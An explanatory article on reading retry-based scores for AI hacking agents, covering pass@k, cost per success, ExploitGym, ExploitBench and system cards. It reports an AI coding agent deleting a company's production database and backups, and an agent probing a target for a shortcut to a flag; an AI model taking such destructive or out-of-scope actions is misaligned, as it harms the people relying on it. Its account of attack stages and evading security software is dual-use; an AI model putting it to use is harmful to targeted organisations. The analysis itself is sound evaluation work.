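# Offline and live-target retries in AI-assisted hacking: how to judge a score based on repeated attempts

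## Why a retry is cheap on a copy and can be costly on a live system

Evaluators usually measure how well an AI system can hack by letting it try a task many times and counting the successes. How well the count predicts the result of a real attack depends on where the failed tries would happen. Suppose an AI agent is attacking a program that a company runs on its server. If the agent has its own copy of the program, it can crash the copy 500 times, restart it after each crash and get in on try 501 without anyone at the company knowing. If the same agent, with the same skill, works directly on the company's server, the first crash may raise an alarm. An engineer then reads the logs, and somebody blocks the connection or repairs the program before the agent can make a second try.

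The offline copy in this example is a version of the target software or network that the attacker controls and can reset at will. The server is a live target, the real system, which the attacker cannot reset and which other people may be watching. A try is a single action against either one that could succeed or fail, such as launching an exploit or entering a password.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits, agents and verifiers

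A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider make it do something it should refuse to do. Often the first sign of one is only a crash. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to give the attacker something specific, such as the ability to run commands on the machine. Getting from a crash to a working exploit takes a lot of work, and people who write exploits fail many times along the way.

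An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run a command, read the output and choose the next command, repeatedly and without human input. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, an April 2026 blog post, contrasts this with the practice of a year earlier, when people asked a chatbot to find bugs in a file and write a report. That sometimes worked very well, but it mostly produced reports of bugs that nobody could trigger, which flooded the programmes that pay for bug reports. An agent can test its idea and change it if the test fails.

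To learn from its failures, an agent needs a verifier, an automatic check that tells it whether a try worked. Exploits are easy to check because, as the security researcher Sean Heelan (2026) explains in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, an exploit lets you do something you should not be able to do, so you run it and see whether you now can. On an offline copy, the attacker controls the verifier and can run it as often as they like. On a live target, the only way to find out whether a try works is often to make it, where anyone monitoring the system can see it.

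### The older case: guessing passwords

Security researchers drew this distinction for passwords long before there were AI agents to test. A well-run website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who steals the file of hashes can do the same on their own computer, hashing and comparing one guess after another. This is offline guessing, and only the attacker's computing power limits it. An attacker without the file has to guess online by sending each guess to the login page, where the site can slow the guesses down or lock the account.

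In *Pushing on String*, Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot (2016) roughly estimate that a defender should expect at most one million guesses per account from an online attack and at least 10^14 from a credible offline one, a hundred million times as many.

The offline figure assumes an attacker who runs 1,000 graphics processors for four months, each making 10 billion guesses a second. That makes about 10^20 guesses, or 10^14 per account for a stolen file of one million accounts. The authors call their estimates coarse, and the offline one depends on the hardware the attacker is assumed to own. But they chose a maximum for the online figure and a minimum for the offline figure to avoid exaggerating the gap.

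Defenders can reduce the number of guesses an attacker can make both online and offline. To limit offline guessing, they can use a deliberately slow hash. A hash that takes 10,000 times as much computation cuts the attacker's hundred trillion guesses to ten billion, which is still ten thousand times the online figure. Defenders cannot slow the hash indefinitely, because the site has to compute it whenever a user logs in.

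Refusing online guesses protects an account much more than checking them slowly does. *Pushing on String* gives the example of a password that would fall within a million guesses, on a site that takes a hundredth of a second to check each one. If the site never refused a guess, the attacker would get in within about 2 hours and 47 minutes. The site protects the account by counting failed guesses and responding to them.

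The current American standard for government systems, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US standards agency NIST, requires a site to disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account. The owner must then link a password to the account again. Agencies may set a lower limit. NIST chose 100, according to the chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, as a compromise between the chance of a lucky guess (100 tries at a random six-digit code succeed one time in 10,000) and the trouble of account recovery for people who reach the limit by accident. A program that gets a hundred trillion guesses at a stolen file may therefore get only 100 at the login page before the password is disabled. A patient attacker may get more in all, because a successful login by the owner should reset the count.

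An attacker with a stolen password file can retry at will because the file lets them check guesses privately. Defenders can prevent this. *Pushing on String* describes sites that keep a secret key inside a dedicated hardware module and make every password check pass through it. A thief who copies the password file but not the key can't check guesses offline and must go back to the login page. Even without such hardware, attackers get the chance to guess offline less often than people assume. *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, found that offline attacks had been possible in only a minority of the breaches then recently reported. Similarly, an AI agent can retry offline only if the attacker can get a faithful copy of the target. Anyone can download an open-source program, but a company's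 internal network is harder to copy.

Attackers can rely more on a password recovered offline than on an exploit perfected on a copy. The password will work at the login page unless the owner has changed it or the site also requires another form of verification, but the exploit may fail on the live system.

### Heelan's argument about offline search

Heelan applied the distinction to AI agents in January 2026, after agents he had built on two commercial models wrote more than 40 working exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. He concluded that people should prepare for the "industrialisation" of many parts of hacking. By this he means that the limit on what a state or a criminal group can do would be the number of tokens it can spend, and no longer the number of hackers it employs. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and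 writes; sellers of AI models charge by them, so they serve as a measure of computing effort.)

Heelan argues that a task must meet two requirements to scale in this way. First, an agent must be able to search for solutions without human help. This requires an environment to work in, suitable tools and a model with enough basic competence to take in what it sees and make sensible choices. Without that competence, extra tokens produce more activity but don't cover more of the possible solutions. Second, the agent needs a fast, accurate verifier that also works without a human. Exploit writing meets both requirements about as well as any task could. When Heelan made his challenges harder, he kept getting solutions by using more tokens, and he reached the limit of his budget before the limit of the models' ability.

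Heelan also notes that some problems allow the agent to do all its searching offline and bring only the finished solution to the target. These suit the kind of large-scale search that current models seem to be good at. Other problems require the agent to search while it interacts with the real environment, and in some of those environments a wrong action ends the search for good. Heelan thinks industrialisation may be harder in those cases, or at least that it is less obvious that the models' present abilities carry over.

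Much of a real break-in can't be worked out entirely on a copy. Heelan lists using an exploit to get in, moving from one machine to the next, keeping access, and using that access to take data out. An attacker can prepare for all of these, but part of the search has to happen inside a network whose owners will throw the intruder out if they notice, and one mistake can expose the entire operation. Heelan writes that his experiments "provide less information" about such tasks.

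Heelan says only that his experiments could not show whether agents are bad at working under threat of discovery. In a test where failure has no consequences, an agent that succeeds after 50 noisy tries and an agent that could have succeeded with two careful ones are both recorded as successful, so a high score could come from either kind of attacker.

He also doesn't expect the harder tasks to stay out of reach. He says that if people believe they can build models that automate programming and run live computer systems, it would be strange for this sort of hacking to turn out to be impossible.

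### The sign to watch

Criminals and spies rarely publish their results, so Heelan proposes watching a similar but legal job, site reliability engineering. Site reliability engineers (SREs) keep a company's live services running. Like an intruder in a network, they work on a system they cannot simply reset, and some of their mistakes cannot be undone. Heelan's example is deleting the production database, which holds the company's real data. In January 2026, he knew of no company that had fully automated this job. If companies began selling agents that did it successfully using general-purpose models, he would think it more likely that the same models could work inside a victim's network.

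The kind of final mistake he described soon happened at a real company. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 misread a routine task at PocketOS, a small software company, and deleted the database and its backups, which caused a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took a single call to the company's cloud provider, as Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. If the agent had been working on a disposable copy of the database, it could have made the same error a hundred times and lost only a few minutes.

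The technology has still moved quickly. In May 2026, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 90 faults planted in live, production-like systems, which an agent has to diagnose and repair. Between 40.4% and 78.5% of the repairs succeeded, depending on the agent and the model. By October, the software company Cognition was selling an on-call agent that runs on general models from the leading laboratories. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent diagnosed and repaired every fault in SREGym-Lite, a 17-fault version of the benchmark, with either of two recent models. One customer, AngelList, has had it handle half of its incidents from start to finish. The product Heelan said to look for is now on the market, and by his reasoning that should raise our estimate of what the same models could do in a hostile network.

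How far to raise it is harder to say. SREGym checks the system's health after the agent submits its repair, so an agent that did some damage and then undid it could still get full marks. Rachleff and colleagues themselves warn that real production systems are messier than contained tests. Some companies also don't let the agent take dangerous actions. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the Amazon team behind the coding tool Kiro uses an agent to investigate alarms. The agent has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts, and an engineer decides what to do about its findings. Of the agent's actions, 96.9% only read information.

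The comparison with hacking is weakest for that last figure. Somarouthu can call reading safe because the Kiro agent is allowed to be there. Searching files or querying the wrong machine may expose an intruder, who has no such permission. The intruder therefore lacks the on-call agent's freedom to keep looking around before changing anything.

The same score can therefore describe two very different threats. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, describes a model that solves a task in 1% of its runs. A run is one complete session from a fresh start to success or a set limit. At $1 a run, an attacker who can keep trying will spend about $100 on average before a success, which almost anyone can afford. Irregular contrasts this with a skilled attacker targeting one particular live system, where a failed attempt can alert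 the defenders or permanently close that way in. At a 1% success rate, that attacker's first attempt will almost certainly fail, and there may be no chance to try again. Anyone interpreting a score that allows retries without penalty needs to know when it overstates what an attacker can do.

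## Read the score: what counts as an attempt

Suppose an evaluator runs an AI agent on the same hacking task ten times, starting fresh each time, at $5 a run. The agent succeeds three times. The evaluator could honestly report 30%, 71%, 0.8% or $17, because each figure measures something different about the same ten runs. In the table, n is the number of runs, c is the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

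| Measure | Question it answers | Formula | Result for n = 10, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | How often does a single run succeed? | c / n | 30% |
| pass@k | How likely is at least one success in k runs? | 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) | 71% for k = 3 |
| Verified best-of-k | How likely are k runs, followed by an automatic check, to produce a result that the attacker knows will work? | Same as pass@k if the check never errs | 71% for k = 3 |
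| All k succeed | How likely are k runs to succeed without a single failure? | C(c, k) / C(n, k) | 0.8% for k = 3 |
| Expected cost per success | How much does a success cost on average, counting the failures? | Total cost of all runs / c | $17 |

On a benchmark with many tasks, evaluators usually work out pass@1 or pass@k for each task and then average over the tasks.

### Where the formulas come from

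If an agent succeeds in each run with probability p, it fails k independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.3 and k = 3, this gives 66%, but the table has 71%.

The gap arises because the evaluator doesn't know p and can only estimate it from the three successes in ten runs. Putting estimates into this formula produces an answer that is too low on average. The curve flattens as p grows, so overestimating p raises the answer less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using an estimator from Chen and colleagues, which is the pass@k formula in the table. It calculates the share of possible groups of runs that contain at least one success. There are 120 ways to choose three runs out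 of ten, and 35 of those groups contain only failures. The other 85, or 71%, contain at least one success.

A pass@k score means little without its k. Wei and colleagues report that earlier evaluations used a k of 3 for the benchmark Cybench, 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models (estimated from 16 runs) and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent that solves a task in 5% of its runs would have a pass@3 of 14%, a pass@12 of 46% and a pass@30 of 79%.

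Pass@k also counts a success that nobody could have identified. An attacker with three candidate exploits and no way to test them has to choose one, and if they choose at random, their chance of success is only pass@1. Verified best-of-k therefore better describes what an attacker gets from an offline copy, where they can check every result before using one. Wei and colleagues treat hacking tasks as having perfect verifiers. In most tests that is true because the evaluator has planted a "flag", a secret string that the agent can read only by breaking in, but a real target has no flag. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes agents that, without a clear sign of success, reported false positives, exaggerated minor findings and struggled to tell meaningful access from noise. An attacker who can't build a good check will succeed less often than the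 pass@k score.

The strictest measure in the table is the probability that all k runs succeed, which is p^k for a known p. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs therefore succeeds ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Evaluators report this measure less often for attacks, but *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's model broke through a simulated network in all 12 runs. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt about p, because an agent with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty.

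OpenAI does use the strict measure for defence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether its models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). An attacker makes n attempts, and the defence counts as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of them. The defence's score is therefore 100% minus the attacker's pass@k. If an attacker succeeds at least once in 71% of cases, the defence succeeds in the other 29%.

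### What an average hides

You can't estimate what a persistent attacker could do by putting a benchmark's average pass@1 into 1 − (1 − p)^k, because the average doesn't show how the successes are spread over the tasks.

Suppose two agents both average 10% on a set of ten tasks. The first solves each task in 10% of its runs, so with ten runs per task it should solve about 65% of the tasks at least once (its pass@10). The second always solves one task and never solves the other nine, so its pass@10 is 10%, and its pass@1000 would be too. An attacker who can retry offline would much prefer the first agent, but an attacker who gets only one run, at the task the second agent always solves, would prefer the second.

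Real models differ in this way too. SRE-Bench, one of the tests that OpenAI reports, measures software reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single run and 68.7% within four runs, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the newer model's launch. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task, four runs should have taken it to 96%. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, went from 88.0% in one run to 99.2% in four.

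So with three extra runs, Sol solved 29% of the tasks it had missed, while Astra solved 93% of those it had missed. Most of Sol's failures must have been on tasks it could seldom or never solve, while most of Astra's were chance failures that a retry could fix, a difference that neither pass@1 score shows.

The choice of measure also changes how far apart two models look. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attacks with several stages. Astra succeeded at least once on nine scenarios and Sol on six, so Astra solved 50% more. Averaged over all runs, Astra's success rate was more than double Sol's, at 59% to 27%. Since the scenario that Astra never solved added nothing to its average, Astra must have succeeded in about 66% of runs on the other nine. It may have solved some of those nine on almost every run and others only once.

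### Cost per success

Irregular proposes that evaluators report expected cost per success alongside the success rate, and the example of a 1% success rate at $1 a run comes from that proposal. Irregular also gives two real results from one leading model. On a task about a misused cryptographic scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. On a task that involved moving between machines in a network and exploiting a publicly known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success.

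Irregular also gives the average cost of the runs that succeeded, which was $2.87 for the first attack and $7.15 for the second. These averages are low because a successful run stops at the goal, while a failed one usually continues until it reaches the limit. Using $7.15 as the price of the second attack would understate it by a factor of 135.

Irregular argues that people should treat both tasks as practically solved. A model may have a skill but show it only occasionally, so repeated failure is weaker evidence of inability than it would be for a person. The main obstacle for an attacker is then the price of more runs. Success rates also don't reflect changes in that price. If a new model only cut the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $1,000, its success rate would be the same as the old model's, but many more people could afford the attack. For tasks that a model never solves, Irregular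 wants evaluators to publish how much they spent before giving up, since a failure after $10,000 is much better evidence of inability than a failure after $2.

I find no fault with the arithmetic, but two features of it can mislead.

An expected cost is only an average. An attacker who budgets exactly $224 for the cryptographic task can buy 59 runs, which gives a 64% chance of success. They would need 175 runs, or about $670, for a 95% chance. The estimate may also rest on very few successes. A rate of 4.16% could come from one success in 24 runs. If it did, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.1% and 21%, and the true cost between $190 and $38,000.

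Irregular limits its proposal to attackers who go after many systems, can retry without much consequence and need to succeed only occasionally. It suggests that for a skilled attacker with one live target, cost may matter less than a very high chance of success in a few attempts. For example, at the $965 task's 4.16% success rate, an attacker needs 24 runs on average, about 23 of which fail. Those failures add to the bill on an offline copy, but in a company's network each one is a failed break-in.

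Wiz Research and Irregular applied similar reasoning to ten web security challenges. On three of them, the models found the flag in 30% to 60% of runs, at about $2 a run. The testers concluded that four or five runs would probably be enough, that so few repeats were unlikely to raise alarms, and that the challenges should therefore count as solved. The first claim is right, since even at a 30% success rate, at least one of five runs would succeed 83% of the time. The claim about alarms is a judgement that depends on what happens inside each run, because a company's monitoring software records the requests that reach the website, and one run can send a great many.

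### A run contains many tries

Pass@1 means success in the first run, which may include hundreds of failed tries. Many readers mistake it for success on the first try.

Wei and colleagues describe two nested loops. The inner loop is the agent's usual cycle of commands and results, repeated for up to N rounds. If the agent hasn't succeeded by then, the outer loop wipes the agent's memory and starts a new run, up to k times. Pass@k counts only the outer loop. For a target that nobody can reset, such as a login page that locks accounts, they set k to 1. The agent then gets no fresh starts, but it can still make failed attempts within its N rounds.

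Suppose each try has a 1% chance of working and a run has room for 300 tries. The agent will succeed in about 95% of its runs, so its pass@1 is about 95%, even though its first try works only 1% of the time. Real tries aren't independent, because agents learn from their failures and later tries are often better. But an agent can learn this way only if it can keep attacking the target after a failed try.

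Many tests are built to help the agent learn this way. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes several. In CyberGym, the agent has to trigger a known flaw, and it gets live feedback on each candidate input it submits. ExploitBench gives the agent a grading tool to check its files against the target program during the run. ExploitGym allowed each model one attempt of up to two hours per task. When the testers extended the limit to six hours, Claude Mythos went from 157 exploits to 204 out of 898 tasks. This raised its pass@1 from 17% to 23% with no increase in the number of runs.

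Extra time inside a run and extra runs help in different ways. Wei and colleagues found that both raised scores, with diminishing returns, but that an agent sometimes gets stuck repeating the same command, and more rounds seldom fix this. A new run at least gives it a chance to start in another direction. Wiz Research and Irregular saw an agent get stuck on a real case, when they asked it to find how an intruder had entered a customer's system. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour, all focused on the few starting points it had been given, and found nothing, which a table of results would show as one failure. A human investigator who searched more widely found the opening in about five minutes.

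Evaluators can't reliably convert the length of a run into a number of tries. Many of an agent's actions only read source code or plan the next step, so 500 tool calls may contain far fewer than 500 tries. But a single command can start a script that makes thousands of guesses. Agents can also work in parallel. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra had up to 64 subagents and took 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a browser. To count the tries, an evaluator would need a log of everything that reached the target.

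### What to look for in a published score

Four details determine how to read a score:

- The number of runs per task, and how the evaluator combined them. Pooling can go a long way: in a test on smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain), Yan reports working exploits for 207 of 405 contracts, a total that combines the successes of ten models.
- What the evaluator reset, and when. A reset between runs makes the runs comparable. If the target also restarts after every crash within a run, the agent can fail as often as it likes in what the score counts as one attempt.
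- The limit on each run, whether in tokens, turns, hours or dollars. A run of several million tokens leaves room for a lot of failure.
- Who or what verified success, and whether the agent could consult the same check while it was working.

AI companies publish many of these scores in system cards, the reports on testing and safety that accompany a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out two days apart in September 2026 and share two benchmarks, so they are easy to compare. Both companies released newer models in November.

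| Test | Tester | Runs per task | Published score | Limit per run | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | 5 | Best result, or partial results pooled over the five runs | Not stated | Automatic grader |
| ExploitBench | Anthropic | 5 in each of two modes | Average per run; results pooled over three runs; total full exploits | 300 turns | Automatic grader |
| ExploitGym | OpenAI | Not stated | Share of tasks solved, by tokens used | Token cap, no time cap | Secret flag and an AI judge |
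| ExploitGym | Anthropic | Not stated | Number of tasks solved | 2 hours or 6 hours | Secret flag and an AI judge |
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | 4 | pass@1 and pass@4 | Not stated | Six objectives per task |
| Firefox 147 | Anthropic | 5 | Share of all 250 runs | Not stated | Copying a secret file |

OpenAI and Anthropic count attempts differently on ExploitBench, which makes their scores less comparable. The benchmark has 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards credit for 16 steps on the way to full control of the program. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five runs reaches full control. Astra scored 100%, which it could have done even if four of its five runs on every flaw had failed. Anthropic pools three randomly chosen runs for its equivalent score. If a model had a 50% chance of reaching full control in each run, it would be expected to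 do so at least once on 97% of the flaws with five runs, but on 88% with three. OpenAI also suspects that Astra's score is inflated because the model had seen some of these old flaws in training.

Anthropic also publishes the raw count, which is more useful. Mythos 5.1 reached full control in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. In half of those runs, if the model stopped early without full control, the test software prompted it to keep trying in the same conversation. The evaluators still counted this as one run.

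Readers can sometimes use raw counts to work out a stricter measure than the one published. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 had five runs at each of 50 categories of crash and produced a full exploit in 245 of the 250 runs. The five failures can affect at most five categories, so the model succeeded in all five runs on at least 45 of the 50. That is strong evidence of consistency from run to run, though the target lacked the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences.

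On ExploitGym, the model under test also served as Anthropic's judge. This is a limited concern because the secret flag already proves that the agent broke in, and the judge decides only whether it used the intended flaw. For the public ExploitBench leaderboard, Anthropic ran its own models and gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them.

Costs are harder to find. OpenAI's card includes Irregular's estimate that a success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token, but it gives no dollar figure. Anthropic gives no costs for its results on these tests. Irregular points to two earlier documents that did include costs. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 card gave the average cost of a run on CyberGym, and an update for GPT-5.2 gave the average cost per success on Irregular's own challenges.

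Neither company reports how many tries failed in successful runs. The September cards therefore show how often a run ends with a working exploit, but not how often the first exploit an agent launches will work.

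## Sort the attack into steps that can be rehearsed and steps that cannot

A score based on repeated runs applies to the parts of an attack that a real attacker could also repeat. To find those parts, list the stages of the intrusion and ask three questions about each:

1. Can the attacker obtain a faithful copy of whatever this stage acts on?
2. Can the attacker check on the copy whether the stage has succeeded?
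3. Can a wrong move on the live system end the attempt?

The first two answers show how much of the search can move offline. An attacker who has a copy but no way to check success can practise, but won't know when an attack works. The third shows how much it matters that the rest has to happen live. If nobody watches a server and it restarts itself after every crash, the attacker can keep trying on the server itself, and a repeated-run score describes their chances fairly well.

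These are the usual answers for an attack on a company's network:

| Stage | Faithful copy? | Can the attacker check success on it? | Can a wrong live move end the attempt? | Where the search happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a vulnerability | Yes, if the attacker can download or buy the software | Usually: the program crashes or does something it should refuse to do | No, while the work stays on the copy | Offline |
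| Writing an exploit | Yes, on the same condition | Yes: run the exploit and see | No, while the work stays on the copy | Offline |
| First entry | In part: the program, but often not its exact version and settings | In part: whether the exploit works on the copy | Yes | Prepared offline, settled live |
| Moving between machines | Seldom: an outsider doesn't know the layout or the accounts | Single techniques, but not the route | Yes | Mostly live |
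| Keeping access | In part: the operating system and security products, but not the people watching | Whether access survives a restart, but not whether anyone notices | Yes | Mostly live |
| Taking data | Seldom: an outsider doesn't know what is there or where | Whether a transfer method works, but not whether it will pass unnoticed | Yes | Mostly live |

The last four rows are the tasks for which Heelan thought that some of the search must take place in the real environment.

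Which steps can be rehearsed depends on the attacker as well as the target. A former employee who remembers the network's layout, or a group that broke in last year and took the network diagrams, can build a much better copy of the network than a stranger can. They can therefore rehearse part of the step in the fourth row offline.

### Exploit writing, the clearest offline case

In Heelan's experiment with QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, every step took place offline. One of his agents had found the flaw, and no public exploit for it existed. He gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 six scenarios, which varied the protections the exploit had to get past, what it could assume about the program's memory, and what it had to achieve. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, and together they produced more than 40 exploits.

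Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens. With Opus 4.5, a full run cost about $30, so ten cost about $300. The agents solved most of the challenges in less than an hour by reading the source code, watching the program in a debugger and trying things until something worked. An automatic check then tested each result, so no human had to review it. In some scenarios, an exploit passed if the check received a network connection, which QuickJS cannot make in normal operation.

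The hardest task was to write a given text to a file with several protections on, using a version of QuickJS from which Heelan had removed all file system functions. GPT-5.2 needed 50 million tokens and just over three hours. The successful run cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents in parallel and estimates the true cost at closer to $150. Apart from this added cost, the other three agents did not harm the attempt.

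Heelan also warned against reading too much into results on QuickJS, which has roughly a tenth of the code of the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox and is simpler by at least the same factor. He thought agents could probably exploit the larger interpreters too, either then or soon, but that nobody could be sure without using the tokens to try. The exploits relied on known gaps in the protections, as human exploit writers usually do, and didn't defeat any protection in a new way.

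### ExploitGym and ExploitBench

Two benchmarks published in May 2026 test larger targets. Both start from a known flaw and measure whether an agent can turn it into an exploit.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues, in *ExploitGym*, collected 898 flaws from real software: 520 in ordinary programs from 161 projects, 185 in Chrome's V8 engine and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, used only 41 flaws, all in V8, but graded how far the agent got with each. The two tests allow different retries and feedback:

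| | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | Source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it | Source code, several compiled versions, a description of the flaw and the developers' fix |
| Retries within a run | Free use of its own copy, and repeated tries at a second machine that it can reset | Free use of its own copy, and unlimited submissions to a grader |
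| Feedback | The program's output, and the secret flag if the exploit works | Which of 16 steps the submission achieved, without any explanation |
| Runs per task | 1 | 3, with the results pooled |
| Limit per run | 2 hours (6 in an extra test) | 300 turns |
| Standard defences in the main test | Off | On |

In ExploitGym, the agent develops its exploit on one machine, which has the program but not the flag, and must then use that exploit on a second machine, which has both. The agent can try the second machine repeatedly and request a reset at any time. Because of those resets, the second machine counts as another offline copy for judging a score, even though the setup resembles a rehearsal followed by an attack.

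In one log that Wang and colleagues published, GPT-5.4 took 71 minutes, 447 shell commands and $15.80 to write an exploit for a flaw in V8. It finished the exploit on its own copy, sent it to the second machine and received the flag. Earlier in the run, it had sent that machine at least three scripts to look for a shortcut to the flag, and all of them had failed. The benchmark recorded the run as a success. If the second machine had been a company's server, the three scripts might have alerted the owner before the exploit was ready.

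The researchers reran the tasks each model had solved in the two-hour test, this time with standard defences on. Mythos Preview (an Anthropic model then open only to selected partners) succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. Retrying an attack on an undefended copy is therefore practice for an easier task than most attackers face.

The main score also leaves out some successes that would help an attacker. Wang and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the agent used the flaw it had been given. Mythos Preview captured the flag on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210, often by using a better flaw they had found nearby.

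By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 42.4%, or about 381 tasks, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. OpenAI ran its two models without a time limit, but says they work fast enough for this to make little difference.

ExploitBench keeps V8's normal defences on, including the sandbox meant to contain flaws in the engine. The agent can call the grader as often as it likes, and it keeps the credit for each step it completes for the rest of the run. To earn credit, a submission has to pass three rounds in which the grader changes the layout of the program's memory. This prevents an agent from passing with an exploit that works only under one exact set of conditions. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with hard-coded memory addresses, none of which earned credit.

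Passing three rounds is some evidence that an exploit is reliable, but the evidence is weaker if the agent can submit the exploit for grading as many times as it likes. Suppose an exploit works half the time. It will pass all three rounds in one submission out of eight, so an agent that submits it ten times has a 74% chance of getting credit. An attacker who uses the same exploit once on a live target has a 50% chance of success.

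In May, Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 on 18 of the 41 flaws, at an average of $204 a run. On those 18, it typically succeeded in two of its three runs. None of the eight publicly available models gained full control on any flaw in the standard set-up, although GPT-5.5 did so once with OpenAI's own agent software.

Training on these old flaws may have contributed to Astra's perfect score in September, so OpenAI also built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this set and, while attempting it, found and used two previously unknown flaws. Some of the 20 may be impossible to exploit fully, so the highest achievable score could be below 100%.

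Sol scored only 5.5% on the newer set, but OpenAI attributes this to the 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% from a set-up in which the model hit fewer limits. An attacker working offline has no turn limit, so the higher figure better indicates what they could do with Sol.

These results largely settle Heelan's doubt about program size. Agents can now write exploits for both old and recent flaws in the JavaScript engine of a major browser with its defences on.

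Some of this offline work no longer requires many retries. Anthropic gave three models 50 runs at each of 18 publicly catalogued flaws to see whether they could trigger them, which comes before writing an exploit. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws in all 50 runs, so its pass@1 and pass@50 are the same for those seven. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so for only one. For the other flaws, an attacker with a copy of the software can run the model more times.

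### Targets that an attacker can copy only in part

If the target runs open-source software, an attacker can do almost all the search for a flaw and an exploit offline. They can download the code, read the history of fixes and build the version the target uses.

Smart contracts are even easier to copy, because anyone can see the live system's code and the money it holds on a public blockchain. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 12 real thefts, reported since the start of 2026, in local simulation, with eight runs for each. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money. Best-of-eight is a reasonable measure of the threat to such a target, because the attacker can run all eight attempts in private and carry out only the one that worked, provided nobody changes the contract or moves the money first.

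Widely sold commercial software usually comes without its source code, but a buyer can still run, crash and restart the program. Astra's reverse-engineering results on SRE-Bench show that withholding the source protects software less than it used to. Most of the search for an exploit can therefore move offline for this software too.

Being able to rehearse doesn't guarantee success. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, so the agent may have to find a new one. Astra succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium and 39% of Hard, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any Elite challenges.

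How easily an attacker can rehearse on special hardware depends on the device. Anyone can buy a home router or a security camera, and Heelan was almost certain in January that an agent could produce working exploits from the built-in software of a huge number of such devices in less than a week. A power station controller may be expensive, its maker may sell it only to known customers, and a failed try could ruin it. An attacker can run a thousand copies of a program at once, but may own only one of these controllers. The search can still happen offline, but each retry takes time on a scarce machine, so a pass@1000 measured on software is weak evidence of whether the search would succeed.

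If the target has a custom configuration, the attacker can copy the product but has to guess the owner's settings. They can search for a flaw offline, but can fit the exploit to the target offline only as far as they know those settings. Wang and colleagues note that a different version or configuration can change the Linux kernel's behaviour so much that each build needs its own exploit. An attacker who doesn't know the settings can rehearse against several likely ones, but then has to choose among the resulting exploits without checking which one works on the target, and pass@k stops applying at that point.

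Many companies defend their computers with commercial security software that looks for signs of an intrusion. Attackers can buy it too, install it on their own machines and see what sets it off. This lets them rehearse part of the work of staying hidden, which would otherwise be the hardest work to rehearse offline. But their copy lacks the rules that the target company has added and the staff who read the alerts. Their tests may also not stay private, since many of these products send suspicious files to the vendor for analysis, and the vendor can then update every customer's copy. An attack that sets off no alarm in the attacker's laboratory is therefore weaker evidence of success against the target than an exploit that works there. ExploitBench scores don't measure the ability to evade security products, because Lee and Brumley left it out of their test.

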